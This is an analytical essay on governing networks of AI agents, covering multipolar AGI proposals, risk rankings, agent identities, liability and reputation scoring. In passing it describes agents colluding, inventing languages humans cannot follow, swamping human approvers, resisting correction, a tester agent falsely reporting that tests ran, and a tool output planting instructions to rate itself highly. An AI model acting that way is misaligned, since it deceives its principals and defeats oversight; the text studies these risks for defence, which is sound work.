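Peterson and colleagues want many AGIs that keep each other in check. They describe civilisation as already a superintelligence, made up of people, companies and machines with different aims. It has no single goal, but it tends to improve people's lives because most trade is voluntary, and people trade voluntarily only when they expect to gain. They argue that a single AGI with a carefully chosen goal would be a benevolent dictator at best, and its designers would first have to settle what humanity wants. They conclude that anyone able to control the first AGI should use that control to spread the technology among many parties, so that none can dominate.

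But a developer can choose its own system's goal without help, whereas spreading AGI safely requires rivals to cooperate. Peterson and colleagues recognise this difficulty in discussing defences against advanced nanotechnology. Everyone would benefit from deploying them simultaneously, but each side might strike early for fear that another will. Their plan for AGI also needs secure computers. They say that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that replacing the world's insecure software is so expensive that even a major attack probably wouldn't prompt it. They could reply that a single AGI needs secure computers too, and that no rival could restrain it if its designers chose the wrong goal. That is a good reason to avoid a single AGI, but it doesn't show that many AGIs would protect people rather than just each other.

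Goertzel argues that neither openness nor central control is safe in itself. He says the answer depends on seven conditions:

- whether AGI needs giant computers that governments can monitor;
- whether observers can tell what it is doing;
- how suddenly it improves;
- whether someone can copy it and run the copy alone;
- whether the whole network stays ahead of such a copy;
- whether an early advantage helps attackers or defenders more;
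- whether the people in charge are both well-meaning and competent.

He believes his own AI framework, Hyperon, does well on these conditions. It combines neural networks with logical reasoning that people can read, and it would run on many ordinary computers coordinated by a blockchain. Someone who copied the code would not get the network's shared knowledge or its many participants.

Goertzel concedes that a breakaway group might not need to match the network to cause a catastrophe. A much weaker system could be enough if it gave the group a temporary lead in one field, such as biology. He also admits that a state might rebuild the network's advantages, and that the richest participants might capture the network's governance. To guard against copying, he proposes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* to divide the part of Hyperon that chooses the next step of reasoning into secret pieces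 on many computers. The computers would work out each step together without any of them seeing the whole, so there would be no complete file to steal.

This might stop a thief, but Goertzel acknowledges that authorised users could still ask for something harmful, and that someone could train an imitation on the network's answers. The protection would also be weak until the network had accumulated much knowledge. It also conflicts with his promise that people can see how the system thinks, since nobody could read the most important part. He proposes that auditors check records and cryptographic proofs instead. The design is at an early stage, and the system hasn't reached AGI. The objection still applies to today's open-weight models because anyone can copy their files.

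Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) offers a way to avoid powerful independent agents. In his model, AI develops as a collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might design a circuit, another might test it, and some would help build new services. Together they could do everything a superintelligence could, but none would need long-term goals of its own. Peterson and colleagues note that their own plan resembles an earlier proposal of Drexler's to restrict highly intelligent systems to particular fields, at least until researchers had solved AI safety.

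Customers want agents, which is a problem for Drexler's model. A company that has to choose a service for each step will pay for a program that chooses for it, and that program, together with the services it calls, can pursue a goal over many steps. Drexler expected agents to exist as one product among others, and a defender of his model can add that limits on time, resources and permissions work for agents too. Setting such limits is sensible engineering advice, but it is weaker as a forecast of what owners will do, because an owner who relaxes the limits may get faster results than one who keeps them, and nothing in the model prevents this.

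Tomašev and colleagues accept that there will be agents and want to regulate what passes between them. They suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers would regulate visible transactions instead of trying to align an opaque mind. In a market, overseers can delay a payment, require a permit or keep two kinds of agent apart, but nobody knows how to impose similar controls on the thoughts inside a neural network.

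However, each agent still contains a neural network, so a market of agents keeps the old problem and adds interactions to it. Visible messages may also be hard to understand. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that talk only to each other could develop a language humans can't follow. Tomašev and colleagues raise two more difficulties. First, a market is only useful if it affects the outside world, and every channel that allows this could also let something dangerous out. Second, if humans have to approve important actions, a capable group of agents could send them more requests than they can read. Overseers can slow the market until they catch up, though it would lose some business. This defence is convincing where an operator can see and delay transactions, but on a permissionless network, participants can bypass controls they don't like.

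AI safety researcher Andrew Critch doubts that well-behaved agents are enough for safety. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), he imagines companies that hand more and more of their management to AI. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that humans need to survive. Every step is profitable, and replacing any one company or AI system would change little because competition would push its successor in the same direction.

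Even if people who own obedient AI systems ask them what is happening and understand the danger, they may not stop if each company expects to lose its customers to the others by stopping first. They would need a rule that binds all of them and somebody able to enforce it. Critch's argument therefore supports Tomašev and colleagues' focus on the rules of the market, but it counts against networks where nobody can enforce rules. It also makes Peterson and colleagues' account of voluntary trade less reassuring, since two parties can both gain from a deal that harms a third. Kulveit and colleagues add that the government meant to enforce the rule may itself come to depend less on people.

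Overall, many independent owners protect best against the abuse of power, while an operator protects best against most other risks. An operated market can offer some of both protections if outsiders can hold its operator to account. But a system that starts out decentralised may not stay that way. Tomašev and colleagues warn that one group of agents could outcompete the rest and use its resources to resist correction.

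### A ranking for each arrangement

The order below assumes agents like today's. It leaves out the gradual loss of human influence because the designer of a single system can't prevent that loss. Governments would have to act while they still need their citizens.

| Arrangement | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-operator swarm | Collusion | Shared flaws | Cascading errors | Misuse by the operator |
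| Operated agent market | Competition that rewards unsafe agents | Collusion | Cascading errors | Misuse |
| Permissionless network | Misuse | Untraceable responsibility | Cascading errors | Competition that rewards unsafe agents |
| Decentralised training | Misuse of published weights | Sabotage by a contributor | Shared flaws in copies | Untraceable responsibility |

In a single-operator swarm, collusion is the first risk to guard against because it has already happened on a large scale and the operator didn't stop it in time. Shared flaws come next because the agents, including those that check the others, are often copies of each other. If a swarm approaches general intelligence, misuse by the operator should move to the top because no one else could shut the swarm down.

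In a market run by an operator, unsafe competition deserves attention first because it affects which agents are in the market and could collude or make mistakes. The operator can change the rules, but if it earns a fee on every transaction, it may be reluctant to exclude cheap and popular agents. Anyone assessing such a market should therefore ask who can overrule the operator.

On a permissionless network, nobody can expel a malicious user, and victims may be unable to identify them. Cascading errors rank above competition because they can spread in minutes and nobody can halt the whole network. With competition, buyers have time to learn which sellers are careless.

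In decentralised training, which risk to guard against first depends on whether the organiser will publish the weights. If it will, misuse comes first because publication is irreversible. If it keeps the weights private, sabotage does, because a contributor could plant a flaw that would be in every copy of the model. The organiser can reject suspicious contributions or abandon the run, but only if it notices the sabotage before releasing the model.

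## Registering agents and assigning responsibility

The dishonest tester could return to the market under another name because nothing connected its old name to its owner. To make owners pay for damage, or even just to keep them out, a market needs each agent to have an identity that stays the same from one job to the next and can be traced to a person or company within a court's jurisdiction.

### How an agent gets an identity

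An agent can acquire such an identity in four steps:

1. The owner's software generates two keys, which are long numbers. The agent signs messages with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the agent signed a message and that nobody has altered it since.
2. The owner enters the public key in a registry, along with the agent's address and services. The registry asks the agent to sign a random number, which proves that it holds the private key.
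3. An issuer, such as a bank or a company register, checks the owner's legal identity and signs a statement linking it to the public key.
4. When the agent creates another agent, it signs a statement that the new agent is its own. An investigator can then follow the signatures back to the owner.

Tomašev and colleagues would make the third step a condition of entering the market, and they want the link to an owner to extend to agents that other agents create. If agents belonging to two owners create an agent together, the market would need another rule, such as making both owners responsible for everything the new agent does.

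An agent can be linked to its owner without making the owner's name public. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare this link to a car's number plate. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, while other traders learn only that a real person is responsible.

An earlier paper, *IDs for AI Systems* by Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), proposes an ID for each running copy of a system, such as a single chat session, because an attacker may hijack one copy while the others work normally. The ID could link to the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of the agents that created it or that it created. Suppose an agent malfunctions and spams several forums. Each forum can block the agent's account, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If all the forums see the same ID, they can report it to the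 company that runs the agent, which can shut it down.

An attacker could alter an ID in transit, which encryption prevents, or forge one in a trusted issuer's name, which digital signatures prevent. An attacker could also attach a genuine ID to a different agent, so the system has to bind the ID to each of the agent's outputs. These measures don't stop an owner from lending out an ID or buying something for someone banned from the market, much as an adult can buy alcohol for a minor. A thief with a stolen key could also make an innocent owner look guilty, so investigators shouldn't treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

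Inheritance is the easiest step to evade because a user can copy an agent's conversation by hand into a new session, which then has no recorded parent. A host could look for such copies by comparing everything a user types, but Chan and colleagues consider such invasive measures appropriate only where the stakes are high. Their paper leaves open how people who run agents on their own machines would get IDs, but suggests an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues the certificates that websites use for secure connections.

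### Proving ownership, software and safety

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't tell a buyer which program it runs. The owner of a careful agent could replace its model with a cheaper one overnight and keep the same keys. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose an identity that covers the software as well:

ID = H(program ‖ H(configuration) ‖ owner ‖ salt)

H is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string that changes if the file changes. The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data. The configuration can include hashes of the model's weights and prompt, and the agent's tool permissions and safety rules. The salt is a random number that makes it harder to guess the private details. When the owner updates the agent, a new hash covers the previous version's hash, a summary of the change and the owner's signature, so an auditor can follow the agent's history.

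The agent proves at startup that its software matches the registration. While working, it keeps a log and produces further evidence in batches. In a dispute, it may have to produce a stronger proof about a particular exchange. The proofs are zero-knowledge proofs, which show a claim is true without revealing the code behind it. In a prototype, a proof covering one kilobyte of data took about 50 seconds to generate, and one covering 16 kilobytes took about three minutes. Checking either took less than a tenth of a second.

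Those times are acceptable for settling disputes, but proving every step of a language model's reasoning still takes too much computation. The prototype's measurements also cover only the proofs, not a complete system for collecting the evidence. Many owners rent a model from a company that keeps the weights secret, so they can't hash the weights themselves, and the company would have to certify which version it ran.

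Even a perfect proof of this kind shows only which program an agent is running, not whether that program is safe. If the tester's owner registers a program that skips the tests, the tester can still prove that it is running that program. Somebody has to examine what the program does and issue a certificate if it passes. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could cover which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without approval and how it handles sensitive data. They advise against certifying things nobody can know, such as that an agent will never break a safety rule.

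Certificates can even make a market worse. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often didn't check them. Research from 2009 found that the sites it had certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it hadn't, probably because sites with something to hide gain the most from a badge. Buyers should check the work itself where they can. The analyst's agent could have rerun the tests for much less than a mistake would cost.

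According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), all these schemes were at an early stage in November 2025, and it was too soon to tell whether they would work at scale. Designers can rely on signatures and registries, which are mature technology, but should treat proofs of what software is running as experimental. They should trust a safety certificate only as much as they trust the tests behind it.

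### Sybil attacks

Generating keys costs almost nothing, so one person can create thousands of agents that look independent. In a Sybil attack, someone uses such false identities to gain influence or escape punishment. Chan and colleagues cite a US criminal case against a man who made millions of dollars in royalties by generating music with AI and streaming it from fake accounts.

In a Sybil attack, one operator poses as many separate agents. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that a network can't rule out these attacks under realistic conditions unless a central authority vouches for identities. A network can still make them harder by charging for each identity, requiring a credential that a person can obtain only once, or relying on an issuer that records each agent's legal owner.

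Suppose 10,000 honest agents vote on a market's rules. An attacker needs 10,001 identities to outvote them, which would cost about $10,000 at $1 each or $500,000 at $50 each. If controlling the vote is worth $1 million, neither price is high enough to deter the attacker, yet $50 might put off a student who wants to offer a single agent. In the ERC-8004 registries, which list agents on the Ethereum blockchain, the main barrier to creating another identity is a transaction fee.

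A proof of personhood is a credential which shows that each account belongs to a different person, without revealing who that person is. One person can have good reasons to run a thousand agents, so a market that uses such proofs should allow many agents per person but count them together as one voter.

| Limit | Security | Privacy | Honest users it may exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cost per identity | Fails if false identities earn more than they cost | Good if owners can pay anonymously | People with little money |
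| A credential that each person can obtain once | Good, unless people sell or lend theirs | Good if holders can stay anonymous | People who can't complete the check |
| An issuer that records legal owners | Good if the issuer is honest and sees through shell companies | Poor if the issuer leaks its records | People without documents, or whom the issuer refuses |

The third option is best for an operated market that handles valuable work, because it is the only one under which a victim would know whom to sue. Proofs of personhood could be enough for a forum where agents exchange ideas, since anonymity may protect whistleblowers and people with unpopular opinions.

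### Does mandatory identity recentralise the network?

Advocates of permissionless networks can object that whoever issues identities decides who may trade. This is true if all traders require each other to have an identity from the same issuer. A government could then exclude its critics by pressuring one organisation, and a criminal who bribed one employee could create any number of false owners.

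Having several issuers reduces the danger, but somebody still has to decide which issuers to trust. Websites have the same problem with the certificates they use for secure connections, which many organisations issue. No central body forced websites to adopt certificates, but browsers began to warn users about sites without them. The makers of a few popular browsers therefore have a great deal of influence over which certificates count, even though the power to issue them is spread out. A few companies could gain similar influence if most agents use their software.

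It would be better to require IDs only for transactions that could do serious harm. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues recommend IDs mainly for large payments and for contacting people, and say that agents without IDs should still have access to services, perhaps with usage limits. A network could follow this advice and stay open to anonymous agents for low-risk work. The high-risk part would be less decentralised, but being able to find the owner of an agent that orders dangerous chemicals justifies this.

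### What a tamper-proof log can establish

An identity helps investigators only if they also know what the agent did. In a tamper-proof log, each entry contains a hash of the previous one. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 41. To hide the change, the forger would have to recalculate every later entry, which is easy for anyone who holds the only copy. Other parties therefore have to keep copies of the log, or at least its latest hash. On a blockchain, many computers keep copies. A market operator could get much of the same protection by sending the latest hash to all members every hour.

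With such a log, the drug company could prove that the tester reported success and that its owner then accepted payment. The report alone wouldn't prove that the tests ran, because the log would record a false report too. The log also wouldn't record anything the agents did elsewhere. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly find in their survey *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can help strangers verify identities, permissions and payments, but can't determine whether an agent reasons correctly, has true information or uses a tool safely.

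*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (Carlson, 2019) proposes eleven "axioms" as necessary and sufficient to prevent most known ways in which AGI could harm humanity. Several resemble the measures above: verified identities, codes for every important piece of hardware and software, and a permanent record of their use. Others would license AGI technology, store ethical rules on the ledger, place those rules at the root of the system that controls an AGI's behaviour, and deny resources to any AGI that breaks them.

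The ledger is also meant to control AGIs that improve themselves too fast for people to follow. Each generation would need a licence for key components from the previous generation. Smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically, would withhold the licence until the new generation met the conditions. Carlson imagines perhaps 500 competing AGIs having to agree before the next generation could start. The process would halt if any test failed, much as checkpoints stop a damaged cell from dividing.

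A ledger can protect a rule against alteration, but it doesn't make a neural network follow the rule. Carlson proposes a control system that derives every action from stated values, but acknowledges that this is an ideal. Voting is also a weak check, even with 500 voters, if the voters are copies of one model with the same flaw. Anyone who already has the software can run it on a private computer without asking for a licence.

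Carlson concedes several of these limits. The paper offers no solution for some cases where a malicious person already has the means to do harm, and no guaranteed solution if machines take everyone's jobs. Its definition of morality, which permits all voluntary exchange, may not protect people from an AGI that can persuade them to agree to anything. The axioms therefore fall well short of the sufficiency the paper claims for them.

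Denying resources to dangerous systems is more practical. Carlson suggests that anyone renting servers should pay with a digital token that checks whether the buyer complies with safety agreements and flags rapidly growing demand. This could slow a dangerous system if nearly all suppliers of computing power took part. But they would probably take part only if governments required it, and governments could make the same rule without a blockchain.

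### Who pays for a harmful transaction

Suppose the drug company relies on the untested code and spends $2 million on a laboratory study that a correct analysis would have ruled out. Courts can't order an agent to pay, because agents are not legal persons. The company has to find a person or firm at fault, and the details vary by country.

The drug company would normally claim from the analyst's owner, even though the tester's owner is more obviously at fault for taking money for tests that never ran. The drug company had no contract with the tester's owner. It hired the analyst's agent, which hired the tester, and a business that subcontracts part of a job usually remains responsible to its customer. The analyst's owner could then claim from the tester's owner. Holding the analyst's owner responsible also encourages care from the party that could most easily have repeated the tests. The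 court might reduce the award if the drug company ignored obvious warnings.

A claim against the platform is possible if it promised to check its testers or ignored earlier complaints. Otherwise, its terms of service probably limit what it owes. A claim against the model's developer would be harder still if the tester's owner chose to skip the tests. It would be more plausible if the owner had told the agent to run them and the model had made up the results, especially if the developer knew about this flaw and hid it.

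Few laws deal specifically with agents, but general rules apply to the people who use them. Under US federal law, a contract formed by software can be valid if the software's action is legally attributable to the person the contract binds. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

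In the European Union, a revised directive on product liability covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers will have to compensate people injured by defective products even if nobody proves negligence. A patient injured by a faulty analysis might receive compensation, but the drug company wouldn't, because the directive doesn't cover a firm's financial losses. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but people may still not learn which system it is or who owns it.

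These rules work best when one owner clearly caused the harm. For harm that a group of agents causes together, Tomašev and colleagues look to corporate law. It generally makes a company liable as a single entity, so victims don't have to work out which employee was at fault. The analogy suits a stable group of agents with a registered owner and its own money. It fits the drug company's four agents badly, because they came together for one job and share no assets. Treating groups of agents like companies could also help careless owners avoid liability, since they might put risky agents in a company with no assets. A law that recognised groups of agents should therefore require them to hold capital or insurance.

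Insurance can also make agents safer. If one analysis in 1,000 leads to a $2 million loss, an insurer has to charge at least $2,000 per analysis. If repeating the tests reduces the risk to one in 10,000, the premium could fall to about $200, so owners would have a good reason to repeat the tests. A market could also refuse entry to agents that no insurer will cover. But insurers have little experience from which to estimate these risks, and a flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once.

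Sometimes nobody can find the owner of an agent that has caused harm. In Britain, victims of untraced drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers must fund. The operator of an agent market could set up a similar fund by adding a small charge to each transaction, which would give the operator a financial reason to check identities properly. On a permissionless network, nobody can compel every trader to contribute. Unless the agent has left a deposit, the victim bears the loss, so anyone hiring an anonymous agent has to judge it largely by its past conduct.

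## Building a reputation score

A reputation score is a number that summarises an agent's past conduct and that others use to decide how to deal with the agent. The analyst's agent might have hired someone else if it could have looked up the tester's score and if earlier customers had noticed the missing tests. Whoever designs the score has to decide what counts as evidence, who may rate, how much each rating counts, how quickly ratings lose weight and what happens to agents with low scores.

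### What counts as evidence

The best evidence is an outcome that a program can check, such as whether a payment arrived. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (Xia and Wang, 2026) points out that records of such outcomes are equally reliable whoever passes them on, so the market only has to collect enough of them. No program can check a summary or a translation this way, so the market has to rely on opinions. But opinions only measure whether customers were satisfied. The analyst's agent would have given the tester the highest rating because it didn't know that the tests had never run.

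*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a service on which agents rate tools, data sources and each other on a written scale from 1 (flawless) to 0 (harmful). After an agent uses a tool, a small language model can read part of the result and fill in the rating, which takes little enough compute to do routinely. A dishonest tool could include instructions to give it full marks in its output, so the scale assigns 0 to any output that tries to issue instructions, though this only helps if the model recognises the attempt.

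An agent's popularity is poor evidence of the quality of its comments. Chard and colleagues had a language model score three comments by each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents. An agent's average score had almost no correlation (0.02) with its "karma", the forum's own measure of approval. About 10% of the agents scored below 0.35, mostly for low effort and self-promotion. A second model's scores for 3,306 of the comments correlated strongly (0.85) with the first model's. However, two models can share a bias, and good comments don't prove that an agent would do paid work honestly.

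### From ratings to a score

A simple way to combine ratings is the Beta reputation formula, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced in 2002:

score = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Here g is the number of good ratings and b the number of bad ones. The added numbers give every agent one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one, so a new agent starts at 0.5. An agent with eight good ratings and two bad ones scores 9/12, or 0.75. A rating in between, such as 0.7, adds 0.7 to g and 0.3 to b. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the ratings so far.

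A score of 0.75 could come from two ratings or two thousand, so Cairn also reports a confidence of n/(n + 3), where n is the number of ratings, and moves the score towards 0.5 when confidence is low. With ten ratings, the confidence is 77% and a score of 0.75 becomes 0.69. A single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.46, so one malicious customer can't do much harm.

### Who may rate

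A market should accept ratings only from agents that took part in a transaction. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025) proposes that each customer send the market a signed summary every hour or day. The summary would state how many jobs a hired agent did, how many succeeded, and their quality, delay, cost and risk, without revealing what the jobs were about. The hired agent could confirm the number of jobs. But if both agents have the same owner, they can report and confirm jobs that never took place.

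To deter this, the market would audit a random 1% to 5% of the summaries. If someone submitted one false summary an hour for 50 hours, the chance of at least one being audited would be 39% at the 1% rate and 92% at the 5% rate. The auditor would still have to recognise the lie, for example by comparing the summary with the hired agent's logs. Krishanamachari and Rajesh would also give less weight to reports from unverified identities and let a newcomer's influence grow over several reporting periods.

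Chard and colleagues simulated dishonest raters and averaged the results over 100 runs. Some agents formed a clique whose members did good work only for each other, praised each other and gave everyone else 0. Others always gave wrong answers and rated every other agent 0. Cairn's formula worked against both groups as long as they were in the minority. As the second group approached half of all agents, the system began to label nearly all the honest agents as bad. The change was sudden because the formula counts every rater equally, so whichever side has more raters determines the scores.

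### Weighting ratings by the rater's reputation

A market can instead give more weight to raters who have good reputations themselves. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed such a method in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where some members answered requests with fake files. They assumed that members who provide genuine files are also likely to rate others honestly.

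Each agent starts by dividing its trust among the agents it has dealt with. For each of them, it subtracts the number of bad transactions from the number of good ones and counts a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the total of all the results. If agent A has a result of nine for B and one for C, it gives 90% of its trust to B and 10% to C. Since every agent has exactly 100% to distribute, nobody gains influence by exaggerating. However, an agent with mostly bad transactions gets the same zero as a stranger.

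The algorithm then repeats this calculation until the numbers settle:

t<sup>(k+1)</sup> = (1 − a) **C**<sup>T</sup> t<sup>(k)</sup> + a p

- t<sup>(k)</sup> lists each agent's share of all trust after k rounds, and t<sup>(k+1)</sup> lists the shares one round later.
- **C**, in bold to distinguish it from agent C, is a table with a row for each rater and a column for each agent it rates. Each entry is the fraction of the rater's trust that goes to that agent.
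- <sup>T</sup> swaps the table's rows and columns. Multiplying the result by t<sup>(k)</sup> adds up the trust that each agent receives, weighted by the raters' own shares.
- p lists the shares of a few agents that the designer has decided to trust in advance, such as the network's founders. These shares add up to 1, and the calculation starts from them.
- a is a number between 0 and 1. It sets how much of all trust goes back to the pre-trusted agents in every round.

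Suppose B trusts only A, while C and D trust only each other. A divides its trust as before. Let a be 0.15, and let p split the initial trust equally between A and B. In the first round, C receives 0.85 × 10% of A's 50%, or 4.25% of all trust. B receives 0.85 × 90% of A's 50%, plus 0.15 × 50% from p, for a total of 45.75%. C starts with no trust to pass on, so D receives nothing until the second round. The table shows where the shares settle, and how they would change if a were 0 or D didn't exist.

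| Agent | a = 0.15 | a = 0 | a = 0.15, without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 39.7% | 0% | 49.0% |
| B | 37.8% | 0% | 46.8% |
| C | 12.2% | 50% | 4.2% |
| D | 10.3% | 50% | – |

When a is 0, A and B lose a tenth of their combined trust to C every two rounds and never get any back, so C and D eventually end up with all the trust. When a is 0.15, enough trust returns to A and B to keep C and D at about 22%. If C created a thousand false identities instead of one, C and its false identities would still have the same share, because all their trust has to come through A.

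C still gains a lot from D. Without D, C has nobody to trust, so the algorithm passes C's trust to the pre-trusted agents, and C's share is only 4.2%. If D is a false identity, C has almost tripled its own score by creating it.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced downloads of fake files even when 70% of members conspired. Unlike Cairn's formula, it can withstand a hostile majority, because the pre-trusted agents' opinions count from the start and everyone else has to earn influence. The protection fails if one of the pre-trusted agents joins the conspiracy. Choosing these agents is easy in an operated market, where traders already depend on the operator. On a permissionless network, the founders could choose themselves, but they would then have a lasting influence over everyone's reputation.

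Kamvar and colleagues have several other members calculate each agent's score, so that an agent can't simply give itself a high one. A hash function picks these members, and they settle disagreements by majority vote.

### What cheap identities make impossible

*Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that no symmetric reputation function can be Sybil-proof. A function is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. It is Sybil-proof if nobody can gain by creating false identities. The two properties conflict because an attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of false identities. A symmetric function gives the copy the same scores as the original, so the attacker's version of the best-rated agent scores as high as the real one.

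This result doesn't apply to scores anchored in chosen trusted parties, because a copy of a trusted party isn't on the list. EigenTrust with pre-trusted agents is an example, but it still isn't Sybil-proof, as C's gain from creating D shows. Cheng and Friedman also described scores that are Sybil-proof under certain conditions. Some of them treat trust like water flowing through pipes. If A trusts C with at most 10 units, C's score from A's point of view can't exceed 10, because adding false identities behind C doesn't widen the pipe from A. The drawback is that there is no longer a single public score. The result depends on who is asking, and an agent that nobody in A's circle has dealt with scores zero from A's point of view. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) consider even Cheng and Friedman's conditions too weak and propose stricter ones in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed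 Work Systems*.

Owners can also use new identities to escape a bad record, which helps them whenever an agent's score has fallen below a newcomer's 0.5. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies a convention that prevents this, in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment at first. Suppose an agent can make $100 by cheating once. If newcomers earn $10 less per job for their first 12 jobs, starting again costs $120, so the agent would lose $20 by cheating, but honest newcomers also lose $120.

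Friedman and Resnick proved that no other convention can sustain significantly more cooperation. Their proof assumes a large population in which members meet at random, eventually leave, sometimes make mistakes and can change identity freely. The last assumption doesn't hold in a market that charges for each identity or allows only one per person, so members can trust newcomers sooner.

### Reputation as a way to run a network

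On Bitcoin's blockchain, influence over the shared ledger depends on computing power, and on some others it depends on wealth. In *A Reputation System for Artificial Societies*, SingularityNET and Aigents researchers Kolonin, Goertzel and colleagues (2018) argued that anyone who gathered enough of either could take over. They proposed that reputation should determine influence instead, as well as guide buyers, and hoped this would protect decentralised networks that might give rise to AGI.

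In a simplified version of their method, the latest evidence about agent i is

Σ<sub>j</sub> F<sub>ij</sub> G<sub>ij</sub> R<sub>j</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> G<sub>ij</sub> R<sub>j</sub>

F<sub>ij</sub> is agent j's rating of agent i, from −1 to 1, G<sub>ij</sub> is the value of their transaction, and R<sub>j</sub> is j's own reputation. Σ means the sum over all raters. If a rater with a reputation of 0.9 gives 1 and a rater with a reputation of 0.1 gives −1 for jobs of equal value, the result is 0.8. The system then averages this with i's earlier reputation, weighting each by the length of time it covers.

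Kolonin and colleagues tried the method on Steemit, a social network that runs on a blockchain. The scores matched their impression from reading members' histories. At first a few members had very high reputations and nearly everyone else had almost none, so the researchers used logarithms to narrow the gap. These trials covered ordinary activity, not deliberate attacks, so they give little support to the claim that the method resists manipulation better than existing systems. *A Liquid Democracy System for Human-Computer Societies* (2022) reports further evaluations of later versions on real and simulated data. The method could also let members with high reputations stay in power by rating each other well.

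### Rating each skill separately

An agent that writes excellent code may be bad at arranging payments. Xia and Wang analysed published results for 14 agents, built on models from the GPT-4 era, that had each attempted the same 168 tasks in everyday apps. The agent with the best overall record succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because Xia and Wang used the same tasks to pick the best agents and to measure their success. On a harder set of tasks, the gain in average score shrank from 0.041 to 0.010.

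Splitting a record by skill leaves few ratings for each one, so a score can borrow evidence from related skills. In Xia and Wang's formula, a job in a related skill counts a tenth as much as a job in the skill itself. They found that this lets an attacker use a good record in one skill to get a high rating in another. Suppose an agent has done one note-taking job perfectly and has never attempted a phone task. Its phone rating is (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1), or 100%, because the discount applies equally to the successes and to the total. In their test, the market then sent phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them, and the gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

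Xia and Wang stopped the attack by ignoring related skills until an agent had done at least one job in the skill itself. An attacker can get around this rule by failing one phone job and then doing 64 note-taking jobs, which makes the phone rating 6.4/7.4, or 86%, although 64 jobs take more work than one.

The imaginary ratings in the Beta formula would also help. With them, one borrowed job would give the attacker a phone rating of only 1.1/2.1, or 52%. But 64 borrowed jobs would still give 88%, so the market could also cap the total weight of borrowed jobs. A cap doesn't help in Xia and Wang's own formula, because even the smallest amount of borrowed evidence gives the attacker a perfect rating.

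### How fast ratings should fade

Old ratings become misleading as agents change. In Cairn, a rating loses half its weight every three days, and Krishanamachari and Rajesh suggest a half-life between one and seven days. If an agent has eight good ratings and two bad ones today and does no more work, after three days they will count as four good and one bad. Cairn would then lower the agent's published score from 0.69 to 0.63, mainly because there is less evidence to support it.

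Bad ratings fade just as fast. An agent with 20 bad ratings and no good ones starts with a published score of about 0.10. If nobody hires it, the score rises to 0.37 after nine days, and after a month it is practically the same as a newcomer's. The owner can get rid of a bad record by waiting, without changing the agent's name. Chard and colleagues saw this with simulated agents that did good work at first and then turned bad. The system caught 95% of them within the planned length of the simulation, and customers stopped hiring them. Once the evidence had faded, customers hired them again, and the system had to catch them a second time.

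A market should treat incompetence and dishonesty differently. A short half-life is reasonable for records of slow or mistaken work, because an update may fix the agent. A proven fraud is stronger evidence about the owner than about the software, so it should stay on the owner's record for much longer and count against the owner's other agents.

### What a low score should trigger

When customers stop hiring an agent because its score is low, they also stop gathering evidence about it. Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing agents from a population in which some always gave wrong answers. They measured detection by F1, which is 1 if the system flags every bad agent and no good ones. F1 was 1.00 when customers chose at random, 0.94 when agents with higher scores were more likely to get work, and 0.07 when customers hired only agents with a score of at least 0.5 and some minimum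 confidence.

The last figure means that the system couldn't tell bad agents from untested ones. Bad agents didn't necessarily keep getting work, since the rule was designed to send it elsewhere. A strict minimum also shuts out newcomers, because the system has no ratings on which to base any confidence in them. It would be better to keep giving agents with low scores some cheap jobs that customers can check, and to require a strong record only where failure would be expensive.

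Exclusion works better when agents can check each other's answers. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own private scores for the others. A language model rates every message an agent receives and updates the sender's score. The agent can also ask others about the sender, but it gives little weight to reports that differ sharply from its own experience. Agents avoid passing work to agents they have scored poorly.

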